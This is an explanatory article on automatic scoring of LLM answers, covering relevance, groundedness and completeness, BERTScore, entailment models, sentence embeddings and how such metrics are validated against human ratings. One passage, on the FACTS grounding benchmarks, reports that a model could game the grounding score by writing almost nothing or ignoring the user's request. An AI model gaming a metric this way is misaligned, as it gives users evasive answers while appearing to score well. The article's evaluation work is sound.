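# Judging LLM Answers with Embedding Similarity and Textual Entailment

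## What is being judged, and the two kinds of score

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce far more answers than people could read and mark, so developers use automatic scores. Two common kinds are embedding similarity and textual entailment. Embedding similarity converts two texts into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. Textual entailment uses a second model to estimate whether one text follows from another. Both methods score a pair of texts, so the score means little unless the reader knows which two texts were compared and, for entailment, in which order.

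Much of the demand for judging LLM answers comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and passes them to the LLM, which uses them to write its answer. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as supplying knowledge that the model's training data lacked, which also lowers the risk of hallucination (fluent but invented content). Some risk remains, so somebody still has to check the answers.

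### One question and three flawed answers

Take an imaginary town library. A user asks: "When is Harwick library open, and what does it cost to join?" The system retrieves this passage, the *source*:

> Harwick library opens from 9 to 5 on weekdays and from 10 to 1 on Saturdays. Residents join for free; anyone else pays £20 a year. The building dates from 1911.

A librarian has written a *reference answer* to compare the models' answers with:

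> It opens 9 to 5 on weekdays and 10 to 1 on Saturdays. Residents join free, others pay £20 a year.

Three models reply:

| Answer | Relevant? | Grounded? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The library building dates from 1911." | no | yes | no |
| "It opens 9 to 5 on weekdays and 10 to 1 on Saturdays. Residents join free, others pay £20 a year, and students pay half price." | yes | no | yes |
| "It opens 9 to 5 on weekdays." | yes | yes | no |

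*Relevance* is the degree to which an answer addresses the question, whether or not the answer is true. The sentence about 1911 comes straight from the source but doesn't help someone planning a visit.

*Groundedness* is the degree to which the source supports what the answer states; many papers call it faithfulness or factual consistency. The student discount may well exist, but the answer is ungrounded because the passage doesn't mention it. *TRUE* (2022), which compares 12 metrics on 11 datasets with human labels, uses this strict definition. It doesn't consider whether a statement is true in the wider world, because that judgment depends on the knowledge and beliefs of whoever makes it.

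*Completeness* is how much of the required content an answer includes. Evaluators can measure it against a reference answer, a list of required facts or the source itself. The answer that gives only weekday hours contains no errors, but it leaves out Saturdays and cost.

Real systems also fail in these separate ways. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark for answers written from long documents, counts a response as grounded only if every claim that needs support has it. A model could score well under this rule by writing almost nothing, so the benchmark also disqualifies responses that dodge the request. One such response gave no reasons, such as market trends or operational setbacks, although the document probably contained them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), an update of the benchmark, keeps this safeguard because a model can otherwise "hack" the score by ignoring what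 the user wanted.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) used expert ratings to show that medical answers can be accurate but incomplete. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage for a statement, the statement was factual 97.1% of the time. Yet its answers contained only 66.8% of the statements that experts considered essential, even counting only those for which the system had retrieved and cited the evidence. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 94.0% and 57.1%. The factuality ratings measure truth rather than groundedness, but checking for either would miss omissions, because both checks examine only what the answer states.

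The names of the qualities are less settled than the table suggests. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues use "relevance" to mean the absence of extraneous content. For RAG, they rate the relevance of the retrieved passages instead, because they found human ratings of answer relevance hard to come by. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian local knowledge, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues likewise asked annotators whether an answer gave only what the question called for. The annotators agreed less on this than on correctness, with an average Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.70 against 0.84. In a table of evaluation tools in *RAGChecker* (2024), the "answer relevance" score of the tool ARES requires an answer to address all aspects of the question and to give only correct information from the source, so it combines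 relevance, completeness and groundedness.

### Which text against which

The pair of texts that a score compares is a safer guide than the score's label. Gan and colleagues sort the evaluation of answers this way.

Comparing the answer with the *question* helps judge whether the answer is relevant, and it needs neither a source nor a reference. It can't reveal a problem with the student discount, because the discount is on topic.

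Comparing the answer with the *source* helps judge groundedness. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that an answer can follow its source strictly and still be poor if the retrieved passage has little to do with the question. The same comparison can help judge completeness when the task is to summarise, since a summary should cover the source's main points. It works badly for judging the completeness of an answer to a question, because most of a retrieved passage is usually irrelevant and an answer shouldn't lose marks for leaving that material out.

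Comparing the answer with the *reference answer* helps assess whether it is complete and correct, to the extent that the reference is. References are expensive because someone has to write them. A single similarity score also can't be used to tell which fault an answer has, since the missing Saturday hours and the added student discount both make an answer less similar to the librarian's version.

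### From shared words to embeddings

Older scores count shared words. BLEU, designed for machine translation, measures the share of the candidate text's n-grams (runs of n words) that also occur in the reference, and penalizes short candidates. ROUGE, designed for summaries, usually measures the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate. Its variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

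*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) illustrates the problem with a reference text describing how Apollo 11 landed people on the Moon. One answer copies the reference's phrasing but has the astronauts land on Mars, and it keeps most of the n-grams. A correct paraphrase, with "moon rocks" for "lunar samples", loses many of them and would probably score lower. Rudd and colleagues infer this from the texts and report no measured scores, but *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* cites studies in which BLEU and ROUGE correlated weakly or inconsistently with human ratings of long answers. Word overlap does better on short answers. In *CUS-QA*, where most reference answers are names and brief phrases, Libovický and colleagues found that ROUGE-L's ranking of models agreed slightly better with human rankings than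 that of BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by their embeddings.

An *embedding* is a vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent a piece of text. A *token* embedding represents one word or part of a word. In models such as BERT, it depends on the neighbouring words, so "bank" gets different vectors beside "river" and "loan". A *sentence* embedding represents a whole sentence, or a longer text, as a single vector. The crudest way to make one is to add up the vectors of the words. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) used this method to find promising sentence pairs for a contest in measuring similarity. Newer models learn from examples to give sentences with similar meanings vectors that are close together.

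The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds or thousands of entries.

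Similarity of meaning is a matter of degree. Cer and colleagues collected judgements from annotators who rated sentence pairs from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (the same meaning). In the scale's guide, the pair "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together" scores 2 because the sentences share some details, even though the birds go opposite ways. Similarity in this sense is overlap, and two texts can overlap a good deal while disagreeing about the one fact that matters.

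### Entailment has a direction

*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of classifying the logical relation between two texts. An NLI model takes a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and outputs three probabilities that sum to one: that the premise entails the hypothesis, that it contradicts it, and that it does neither ("neutral"). With the library passage as premise, a good model should put nearly all the probability on entailment for "The library opens on Saturdays" and on contradiction for "The library closes at weekends". It should give neutral the highest probability for "Students pay half price", because the passage neither supports that claim nor rules it out.

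That last case matters for groundedness because a check that looked only for contradictions would not flag the discount. The relevant score is therefore the *entailment probability*. When *TRUE* converts fact-checking datasets to yes/no labels, it likewise counts a claim as inconsistent whether the evidence refutes it or leaves it open.

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping the two texts doesn't change the score. Entailment is directional. "The library opens from 10 to 1 on Saturdays" entails "The library opens on Saturdays", but the second sentence doesn't entail the first. *AWE* (2018), a paper on word embeddings for entailment, argues that no symmetric distance can faithfully capture a directional relation.

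The quality an entailment score can help judge depends on which text is the premise and which is the hypothesis. With the source as premise and the answer as hypothesis, the score helps judge groundedness. With the answer as premise and the reference as hypothesis, it helps judge completeness, because an answer cannot entail information it leaves out. In their Apollo example, Rudd and colleagues use the reference as the premise, which shows that the Mars answer contradicts it. But the reference also entails a bare statement that Armstrong and Aldrin landed on the Moon, so that answer would pass. Only using the answer as the premise shows that it omits the samples and the experiments. Entailment is poorly suited to judging relevance, since a question asserts nothing that an answer could entail or contradict.

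Both families are alternatives to the *LLM judge*, a general language model that a developer prompts to rate or label another model's answer. A judge can read the question, the source and the reference together and can apply whatever definition the prompt contains. But it takes more computation, and Rudd and colleagues list known biases, including a tendency to favor long answers and sensitivity to the order of the answers.

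### Testing a score against people

Researchers test an automatic score by comparing it with human ratings of the same texts. For graded ratings, they usually compute a correlation. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and measures how nearly scores and ratings fall on a straight line. Spearman's does the same with ranks, so only the order matters. In the contest that Cer and colleagues ran, the best system reached a Pearson correlation of 0.85 on English sentence pairs. Neither coefficient depends on how high or low the scores are overall, so a metric whose values all lie between 0.90 and 0.95 can correlate perfectly with human ratings. The correlation therefore can't be used to set the threshold between pass and fail.

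When people give yes/no labels, such as supported or unsupported, a common statistic is *ROC AUC*, the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of supported answers accepted against the share of unsupported answers accepted, at every possible threshold for accepting an answer. The area equals the chance that a randomly drawn supported answer scores higher than a randomly drawn unsupported one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *TRUE* reports ROC AUC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

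Once a threshold is set, plain accuracy can be misleading. In SummEval, one of the datasets in *TRUE*, 81.6% of the 1,600 summaries are consistent with their source, so a checker that accepts everything is 81.6% accurate. That checker's *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught, is only 50%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show that the choice between accuracy and balanced accuracy can change which judge scores higher. They compared two judges on 1,000 responses, of which 83 broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless responses. Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). Collot and colleagues prefer Judge A because their purpose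 is to compare models. If two models truly differ by 10 percentage points in how often they break the rule, Judge A will on average show a gap of about 6 points and Judge B a gap of about 5.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is Pearson's coefficient applied to two sets of yes/no labels. With TP and TN for correct positive and negative verdicts, and FP and FN for wrong ones, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

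It runs from −1 to 1, and a checker must do well on both classes to score high. Unlike balanced accuracy, it also depends on the share of alarms that are correct, and so on how rare violations are. On the counts above, Judge A scores 0.43 and Judge B scores 0.42, practically a tie.

Published figures for different metrics are hard to compare. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) finds that the metrics' developers validated them on different tasks and datasets, with different correlation measures and with human ratings of uneven quality. The level at which researchers compute a correlation matters as much, and *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) describes the two main options. A system-level correlation averages each model's scores over all test items, then compares those averages with the human averages. A sample-level correlation compares metric scores with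 human scores across the models' outputs on each item, then averages the resulting correlations over all items.

Averaging over many answers hides much of a metric's error. For text questions, *CUS-QA* reports that ROUGE-L has a correlation with human judgements of correctness of 0.83 when it ranks whole systems and 0.48 when it scores single answers. The correlation for its LLM judge drops from 0.95 to 0.79. The exact size of these drops deserves little weight, because the two levels use different coefficients and the rankings cover only a handful of models. Still, one would expect metrics to do worse on single answers, and *TRUE* abandons system-level correlation for this reason, because a developer who wants to stop one bad answer from reaching a user cannot rely on an average.

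## BERTScore: matching the tokens of two texts

BERTScore replaces the exact word matches of BLEU and ROUGE with the similarity of token embeddings, so a synonym can get most of the score of an exact match. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the reference. They designed BERTScore to compare translations and image captions with human references, but the score can be computed for any two texts, and evaluators also use it to compare an answer with its source.

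### From two texts to one number

BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, breaking rare words into pieces. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa then processes each text separately. The model has a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector for every token. BERTScore uses the vectors from one layer, which the user or the software sets in advance.

The second step computes the cosine similarity between every token of one text and every token of the other. Suppose that the reference answer is "Residents join free" and a model's answer is "Locals join free online". The similarities in this matrix are invented, but they lie in a range that is realistic for a large model:

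| Reference token | Locals | join | free | online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| join | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| free | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The two occurrences of "join" score 0.98 instead of 1 because their neighbours differ.

The next step is greedy matching, which pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, even if that token is already paired with another. It pairs "Locals" with "Residents". "Online" has no real counterpart, so its closest match is "free", with a similarity of 0.89.

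*Recall* averages the best matches of the reference tokens, and *precision* averages the best matches of the answer tokens. With x₁, x₂, … for the reference tokens and y₁, y₂, … for the answer tokens, and |x| and |y| for how many there are, the formulas are:

R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the example, recall is (0.94 + 0.98 + 0.97) / 3 = 0.963 and precision is (0.94 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.89) / 4 = 0.945. F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.954. Neither the reference nor the library's source mentions joining online, yet the extra word lowers precision by less than 0.02.

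### Weighting rare words

Plain averaging gives "the" as much influence as "Saturday". BERTScore can instead weight each token by its *inverse document frequency* (idf), which is high for rare tokens. If m of the M reference texts in the test set contain the token w, its weight is

idf(w) = −log(m / M)

A token that occurs in every reference gets a weight of 0, and one that occurs in a single reference out of 1,000 gets about 6.9 (with natural logarithms). Recall is then a weighted average. With invented weights of 3 for "Residents", 2 for "join" and 1 for "free", recall in the example is (3 × 0.94 + 2 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.97) / 6 = 0.958. Precision is weighted the same way, also with weights from the reference texts.

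Zhang and colleagues found that weighting helped only a little or not at all with translations, so they left it out of most of their experiments. It helped more with image captions, where content words matter most. In the documentation of their software, *bert-score 0.3.13* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2023), they also warn that the weights become inaccurate when the set of references is small. A developer with thirty test questions is probably better off without the weights.

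### Rescaling the score

Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but BERTScore values fall in only a small part of that range. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by BERTScore's developers, reports that scores from the large RoBERTa model often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. A raw score of 0.90 may therefore be a poor result.

The remedy is a linear transformation:

rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

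The baseline b is the average score of sentence pairs that the developers drew at random from a large collection of web text. Two random sentences have almost nothing in common, so b is roughly the score that unrelated sentences get for a given language, model and layer. Precision, recall and F1 each have their own baseline.

In the documentation's sample run with the large RoBERTa model, rescaling changes a raw F1 of 0.959 to 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. With that baseline, the F1 of 0.954 in the invented example becomes (0.954 − 0.83) / 0.17 = 0.73. A score below the baseline would be negative.

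Rescaling multiplies every difference between scores by the same factor, here about six. This makes the scores easier to read without changing their correlation with human ratings or the ranking of answers. Raw and rescaled scores aren't comparable, and published reports don't always make clear which they give.

### What precision and recall mean for each pair of texts

Swapping the two texts turns precision into recall and leaves F1 unchanged (without idf weighting). F1 is therefore symmetric, like the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings, while precision and recall have a direction. What they can help judge depends on the second text:

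| Second text | Precision: do the answer's tokens have close matches in the second text? | Recall: do the second text's tokens have close matches in the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Low if the answer adds material, whether false or merely extra | Low if the answer omits material, so a rough sign of completeness |
| Source | Low if the answer uses material foreign to the source, so a rough sign of groundedness | Low if the answer leaves out much of the source, which matters for a summary but seldom for an answer to a question |

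Precision and recall can separate missing content from added content, which a single similarity score mixes together. The answer that gives only the weekday hours should have high precision and lower recall against the librarian's reference, while the answer that adds a student discount should have lower precision and high recall. The sentence about 1911 should have almost perfect precision against the source because it copies the source nearly word for word, so precision would not show that it fails to address the question.

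Both numbers are only rough signs, because a token in a statement can closely match a token in a text that doesn't support the statement. In "Students pay half price", for example, "students" can match "residents", and "half price" can match "free" or "£20". High precision against the source shows only that the answer uses similar vocabulary in similar contexts.

Zhang and colleagues report two cases in which the choice between precision and recall mattered a lot. In a dataset of shortened texts, recall correlated better than precision with ratings of how well the meaning survived (0.64 against 0.36), and precision correlated better with ratings of grammar (0.47 against 0.29). In a captioning contest with twelve systems, they compared scores with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 and precision −0.105. F1, the variant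 they generally recommend, had a correlation of only 0.322. They suggest that people wanted a caption to name the main objects in the picture, which recall reflects.

### Model, layer and length limit

BERTScore can be computed with different models, and the scores depend on which one is used. The developers' package supports about 130 models. For English it uses the large RoBERTa model by default, although Zhang and colleagues have since recommended a DeBERTa model trained on NLI, whose scores agree better with human ratings. *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score* shows a reimplementation that uses ModernBERT by default.

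The choice of model can greatly affect how well BERTScore agrees with human ratings. On single sentences translated from Czech to English in the 2017 data of WMT, a yearly machine translation conference, the Pearson correlation between F1 and human ratings was 0.595 with the English XLM model, 0.654 with the smaller BERT model and 0.722 with a large RoBERTa model further trained on NLI. Training a model to recognise entailment seems to improve its embeddings for this purpose too. Even with such a model, BERTScore only matches tokens and doesn't output an entailment probability.

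The choice of layer also affects how well BERTScore agrees with people. Zhang and colleagues tried every layer and found that agreement was highest in the middle layers or somewhat later, and fell sharply in the last few. They chose layer 17 of 24 for the large RoBERTa model and layer 9 of 12 for the smaller BERT. They based these choices on translations from 2016, so other layers may be better for answers to questions.

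Smaller details also change the score, including the software version and, with RoBERTa, stray double spaces. The package therefore prints a code that records the model, layer and other settings, and its developers ask users to publish it. A BERTScore reported without these settings is hard to interpret and impossible to reproduce.

BERT and RoBERTa accept at most 512 tokens, including two special markers, so the BERTScore package cuts off everything after the first 510 tokens of a text (perhaps 400 English words). This rarely matters for a translated sentence, but the ending of a long answer has no influence on the score. The effect is harder to notice when the source is long. An answer that draws on page three gets lower precision because the matching tokens were cut, even if the source supports every word of it. The package's developers suggest XLNet for longer texts, but in their own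 tests it agreed less well with human ratings than RoBERTa did. Lightning AI's *BERT Score*, another common implementation, also has a maximum length of 512 but leaves truncation off by default, so the same long text may need different handling there.

### The 2019 validation

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 translation and captioning systems. Their main evidence came from WMT's 2018 metrics contest, which covered 149 translation systems and 14 translation directions. For the human scores, raters saw one translated sentence next to a reference translation and marked, from 0 to 100, how adequately it expressed the reference's meaning (Ma, Bojar and Graham, 2018, *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task*). Each system's score was its average over a test set, which had about 3,000 sentences in most directions.

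At the level of whole systems, the Pearson correlation between F1 and the human scores was above 0.97 in 11 of the 14 directions. BLEU's correlation was also above 0.94 in all 12 directions that didn't involve Turkish, which makes F1's result less impressive. Translation from Turkish to English was the outlier, with a correlation of only 0.499 for F1 and 0.054 for recall.

Only five systems translated from Turkish to English, too few to support much of a conclusion. On those five, the correlations of the metrics in Ma and colleagues' report ranged from 0.041 to 0.970. Idf weighting raised the correlation of BERTScore's F1 from 0.499 to 0.826 on the same systems, but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.453 when Zhang and colleagues tested 10,000 hybrid systems, made by mixing the sentences of real ones. The Turkish result is therefore weak evidence that BERTScore fails on Turkish. The 0.990 for Czech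 to English also deserves little weight, because it too rests on five systems.

Outliers can inflate such correlations even when there are more systems. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) repeatedly drew ten of the 22 English-to-German systems from the following year's contest. Whenever the draw included one particularly bad system, every metric they examined had a correlation above 0.97, because almost any metric can tell a terrible system from the rest. BLEU's correlation was 0.97 over all 22 systems but 0.81 without the two outliers. The correlation for YiSi-1, which like BERTScore compares BERT embeddings, fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, so the outliers had obscured the advantage of using embeddings.

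A high correlation with human scores doesn't guarantee that a metric identifies the best system. Across the Czech-to-English hybrids, F1 had a correlation of 0.978 with the human scores. But when Zhang and colleagues drew 100 hybrids at a time, the one with the highest F1 also had the highest human score in only 17.5% of draws.

The results for single sentences are more useful to someone who wants to judge single answers. The organisers took pairs of translations of the same sentence whose human ratings differed by more than 25 points. They measured agreement with a version of Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of pairs that a metric puts in the same order as the raters, minus the share that it doesn't. For translation into English, F1 scored between 0.264 (from Chinese) and 0.550 (from German). This means it scored the better translation higher in 63% to 78% of pairs, where guessing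 would give 50%. A sentence-level version of BLEU did so in 57% to 71%. BERTScore improved on BLEU but still misordered many pairs with a clear difference in quality.

### Why success with translations doesn't carry over to long answers

In the 2018 contest, the raters and BERTScore both compared the translation with the reference. People may instead judge an LLM's answer against the question, the source, or what they know about the subject. A comparison with the reference can't reproduce those judgements unless the reference contains everything they depend on.

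Translations also suit token matching unusually well. The original sentence determines what a translation should contain, so two good translations have similar lengths, and nearly every word of one has a counterpart in the other. But two good answers to "How should I prepare for a job interview?" may share hardly any advice, so either would get a lower BERTScore when the other is the reference. Even for the short factual answers in *CUS-QA*, as the previous section noted, BERTScore ranked models slightly less well than simple word overlap did.

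An error affects the average less in a longer text. If one wrong word lowers a token's best match from 0.97 to 0.89, the average falls by 0.008 in a ten-token sentence but by only 0.0004 in a 200-token answer, far less than the effect of a harmless change of style. Zhang and colleagues noticed that even in short sentences, BERTScore gave high scores to translations that had "English" instead of "German" or "Tuesday" instead of "Monday". Changed numbers and negations cause similar problems.

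A long text also has more tokens to choose from, so greedy matching is more likely to find a similar one by chance. The usual baseline b doesn't correct for this, because it comes from pairs of single sentences. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) kept machine translations fixed, damaged the references and recorded how far the scores fell. Typos in 30% to 90% of a reference lowered BERTScore by 0.094 on average. Appending a neighbouring sentence that the original didn't support lowered it by only 0.023. Since F1 treats the two texts alike, adding an irrelevant sentence to an answer would probably lower its score by about as little.

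Finally, a copy of the reference always gets the highest possible score, so no answer can score higher by being better than the reference. This was a small problem when machines translated much worse than people. But Kim and colleagues report that the human reference didn't rank first in any of the three language pairs they examined from WMT's 2024 campaigns, and that raters found errors in 19% to 42% of its segments. A strong LLM may likewise write a better answer than the reference and lose marks for the improvements. Kim and colleagues still included BERTScore in their tests because many researchers use it, although newer metrics had surpassed it.

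### Optimal matching and scores trained on human ratings

Greedy matching allows any number of tokens to share one counterpart. Zhao, Peyrard and colleagues (2019), in *MoverScore*, replaced it with *optimal transport*, which treats matching as moving weight from one text to the other. Each text has a total weight of 1, divided among its tokens. All of the answer's weight must move to the reference, and each reference token can receive only its own share. MoverScore looks for the cheapest way to do this:

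minimise Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Here Cᵢⱼ is the distance between the embeddings of reference token i and answer token j, and Fᵢⱼ is the weight that moves between them.

If all tokens in the invented example have equal weight within their text, each of the three reference tokens can receive 1/3 and each of the four answer tokens must send 1/4. The answer's "free" sends its 1/4 to the reference's "free", which leaves room for only 1/12 from "online". The rest of "online" must go to "Residents" and "join", which resemble it less. The best plan has an average similarity of 0.939, below both the precision of 0.945 and the recall of 0.963. The real MoverScore uses distances and idf weights, but the principle is the same. Optimal matching penalises surplus words more heavily, which sounds desirable for catching unsupported additions.

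Optimal matching has made little difference in practice. Zhao and colleagues reported that MoverScore agreed with human ratings better than BERTScore did, but Chen, Belouadi and Eger couldn't confirm in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) that the matching method was the reason. When the two metrics used the same BERT model on single sentences from WMT's 2017 data, both had an average correlation of 0.718. MoverScore reached 0.737 only with a model further trained on NLI. Zhang and colleagues ran BERTScore with that model and also found no consistent advantage for optimal matching. MoverScore also discards punctuation and parts of words before matching, and Chen and colleagues found that such preparation can matter more than the matching method, especially in languages with many word endings, such as Turkish and Russian.

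A larger change is to train a model on human judgements, so that it learns which differences matter. *BLEURT* (2020) introduced a score of this kind, built on BERT. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022) describes its training. The developers started with an ordinary BERT model and made altered copies of Wikipedia sentences by dropping words, letting BERT fill in blanks, or translating the sentences into another language and back. The model first learned to predict several signals for each pair of original and copy, including its BLEU score, its BERTScore and whether one sentence entailed the other. The developers then trained it on human ratings, which are scarce. A later version, BLEURT-20, learned from ratings that WMT collected between 2015 and 2019, according to *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024).

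BLEURT still compares a candidate with a reference, but it returns a single score, with no precision or recall to show whether something is missing or unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues also warned that trained metrics may work poorly outside the domain they were trained on. A model trained on ratings of translated news has had little chance to learn what makes an explanation complete.

BEM (BERT matching) comes closer to the task of judging answers. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022) introduced it as a BERT model trained on people's judgments of whether a candidate answer was equivalent to a reference answer. The model assessed question-answering systems better than word overlap or other similarity measures did, and it worked on systems and questions that were absent from its training data. Equivalence is a stricter standard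 than similarity. "Monday" and "Tuesday" have similar embeddings, but they are different answers to "When is the library closed?"

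## Scoring relevance with sentence embeddings

BERTScore suits pairs of texts that should contain the same words or close synonyms. A question and its answer seldom do, so scoring relevance requires a looser comparison. Sentence embeddings allow this by representing a text of any length as a single vector. Developers compare the answer's vector with the vector of the question or a reference answer, or they have an LLM write new questions from the answer and compare their vectors with the original question's.

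### One vector for a whole text

A model such as BERT produces one vector per token. The obvious way to get a single vector is to average them, which is called *mean pooling*. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) found that this works poorly with an ordinary BERT model. On seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, the cosine similarity of the averaged vectors had a mean Spearman correlation of 0.55 with the ratings. Averaged GloVe vectors, which are older word embeddings that don't depend on context, reached 0.61.

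Reimers and Gurevych fixed this by training BERT further on about a million labelled NLI pairs. They ran the same BERT model on both sentences of a pair and pooled the results into two vectors, u and v. A small classifier took u, v and the difference |u − v| and predicted entailment, contradiction or neither. They used its errors to adjust BERT's weights too, so BERT learned to produce sentence vectors that carry the information needed for this prediction. After training, they dropped the classifier and compared the vectors by cosine similarity. The mean correlation rose to 0.75.

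Sentence-BERT is a *bi-encoder*, which processes each text separately. A *cross-encoder* reads both texts together and outputs a score directly. It is usually more accurate because it can compare the texts word by word, but it has to run again for every pair. Reimers and Gurevych estimated that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences would take 65 hours with a BERT cross-encoder and about 5 seconds with Sentence-BERT. That speed is essential for search but matters much less for evaluation, where each answer has only one question and perhaps one reference to compare it with.

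Most later embedding models rely on *contrastive* training, which moves the vectors of related texts, such as two paraphrases or a question and its answer, closer together and pushes other vectors apart. Some current models are adapted LLMs with billions of parameters. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), a study of how alike LLM responses are, uses Qwen3-Embedding-8B and repeats its analysis with jina-embeddings-v5-text and QZhou-Embedding, with largely consistent results. But comparing two responses still produces a single number, which, as the study points out, doesn't show what makes them alike or different.

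What counts as similar also depends on the training data. Reimers and Gurevych tested Sentence-BERT on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, where two arguments counted as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. With all three topics in the training data, Sentence-BERT scored almost as high as the cross-encoder (0.74 against 0.75). When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, Sentence-BERT's score fell to 0.51 and the cross-encoder's to 0.57.

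### Comparing the answer with the question

The most direct relevance score is the cosine between the embeddings of the question and the answer, but it can favour a restatement of the question over a good answer. For the library question, "When is Harwick library open, and what does it cost to join?", a good reply is "9 to 5 on weekdays, 10 to 1 on Saturdays. Free for residents, £20 a year for others." This reply shares almost no words with the question and never mentions a library. "You would like to know when Harwick library is open and what it costs to join" gives the user no information, yet almost any embedding model would place it very close to the question. Contrastive training on questions and answers should bring the good reply closer, but the restatement would probably remain closer.

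Two recent studies of other tasks also found that similarity is a poor measure of relevance. *HistoRAG* (2026) describes a RAG system for historians. For 120 passages from readers' letters, the system's similarity scores had a Spearman correlation of only 0.275 with relevance scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed a rubric written by historians. The similarity scores all lay between 0.733 and 0.808, which may have weakened the correlation, and Gemini's scores may not match human ratings.

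*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) compares embedding similarity with human judgements of relevance. Three annotators chose which of a user's attributes were relevant for personalising a response. Selecting attributes by embedding similarity reproduced the majority's choices with an F1 of 0.384. Keyword search scored 0.243, and LLM judges did much better than either method.

### Comparing the answer with the reference answer

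Comparing an LLM's answer with a reference answer is fairer than comparing it with the question, since both texts are answers. However, the similarity score then no longer measures relevance alone. An off-topic answer gets a low score, but an incomplete or incorrect answer may get one too.

Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, proposed a cross-encoder to compare a model's answer with the reference and called the score SAS. They trained it on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. In their example, the reference is "40,000" and the model's answer is "tens of thousands". Word overlap is zero, SAS is 0.55 and the human rating is 0.50.

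They tested SAS, a bi-encoder and several older scores on short answers that people had sorted into three classes: different, roughly similar or equivalent. These are the Pearson correlations with the human labels on two English datasets:

| Score | SQuAD, no shared words | SQuAD, some shared words | NQ-open, no shared words | NQ-open, some shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
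| ROUGE-L | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Bi-encoder cosine | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| SAS | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.54 |

Each SQuAD pair consists of two human answers to the same question. Only the NQ-open pairs compare a model's answer with a reference, as an evaluator would, and both the bi-encoder and SAS agreed less with people on those pairs. When the two answers in an NQ-open pair shared words, the bi-encoder did hardly any better than word overlap. The follow-up paper *Evaluation of Semantic Answer Similarity Metrics* (2022) reports that BERTScore with a similarity-trained model beat SAS on the NQ-open pairs without shared words, and that neither did well on names.

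*SemScore* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) applied the idea to longer responses. It used all-mpnet-base-v2, a bi-encoder trained on a billion sentence pairs, to embed each response and a human-written reference, then took the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Twelve models responded to 252 instructions, ranging from blog post suggestions to coding problems, and people graded the responses from A to D. SemScore's average scores correlated with the average grades more strongly than those of any other metric tested (Pearson 0.970, Kendall 0.879).

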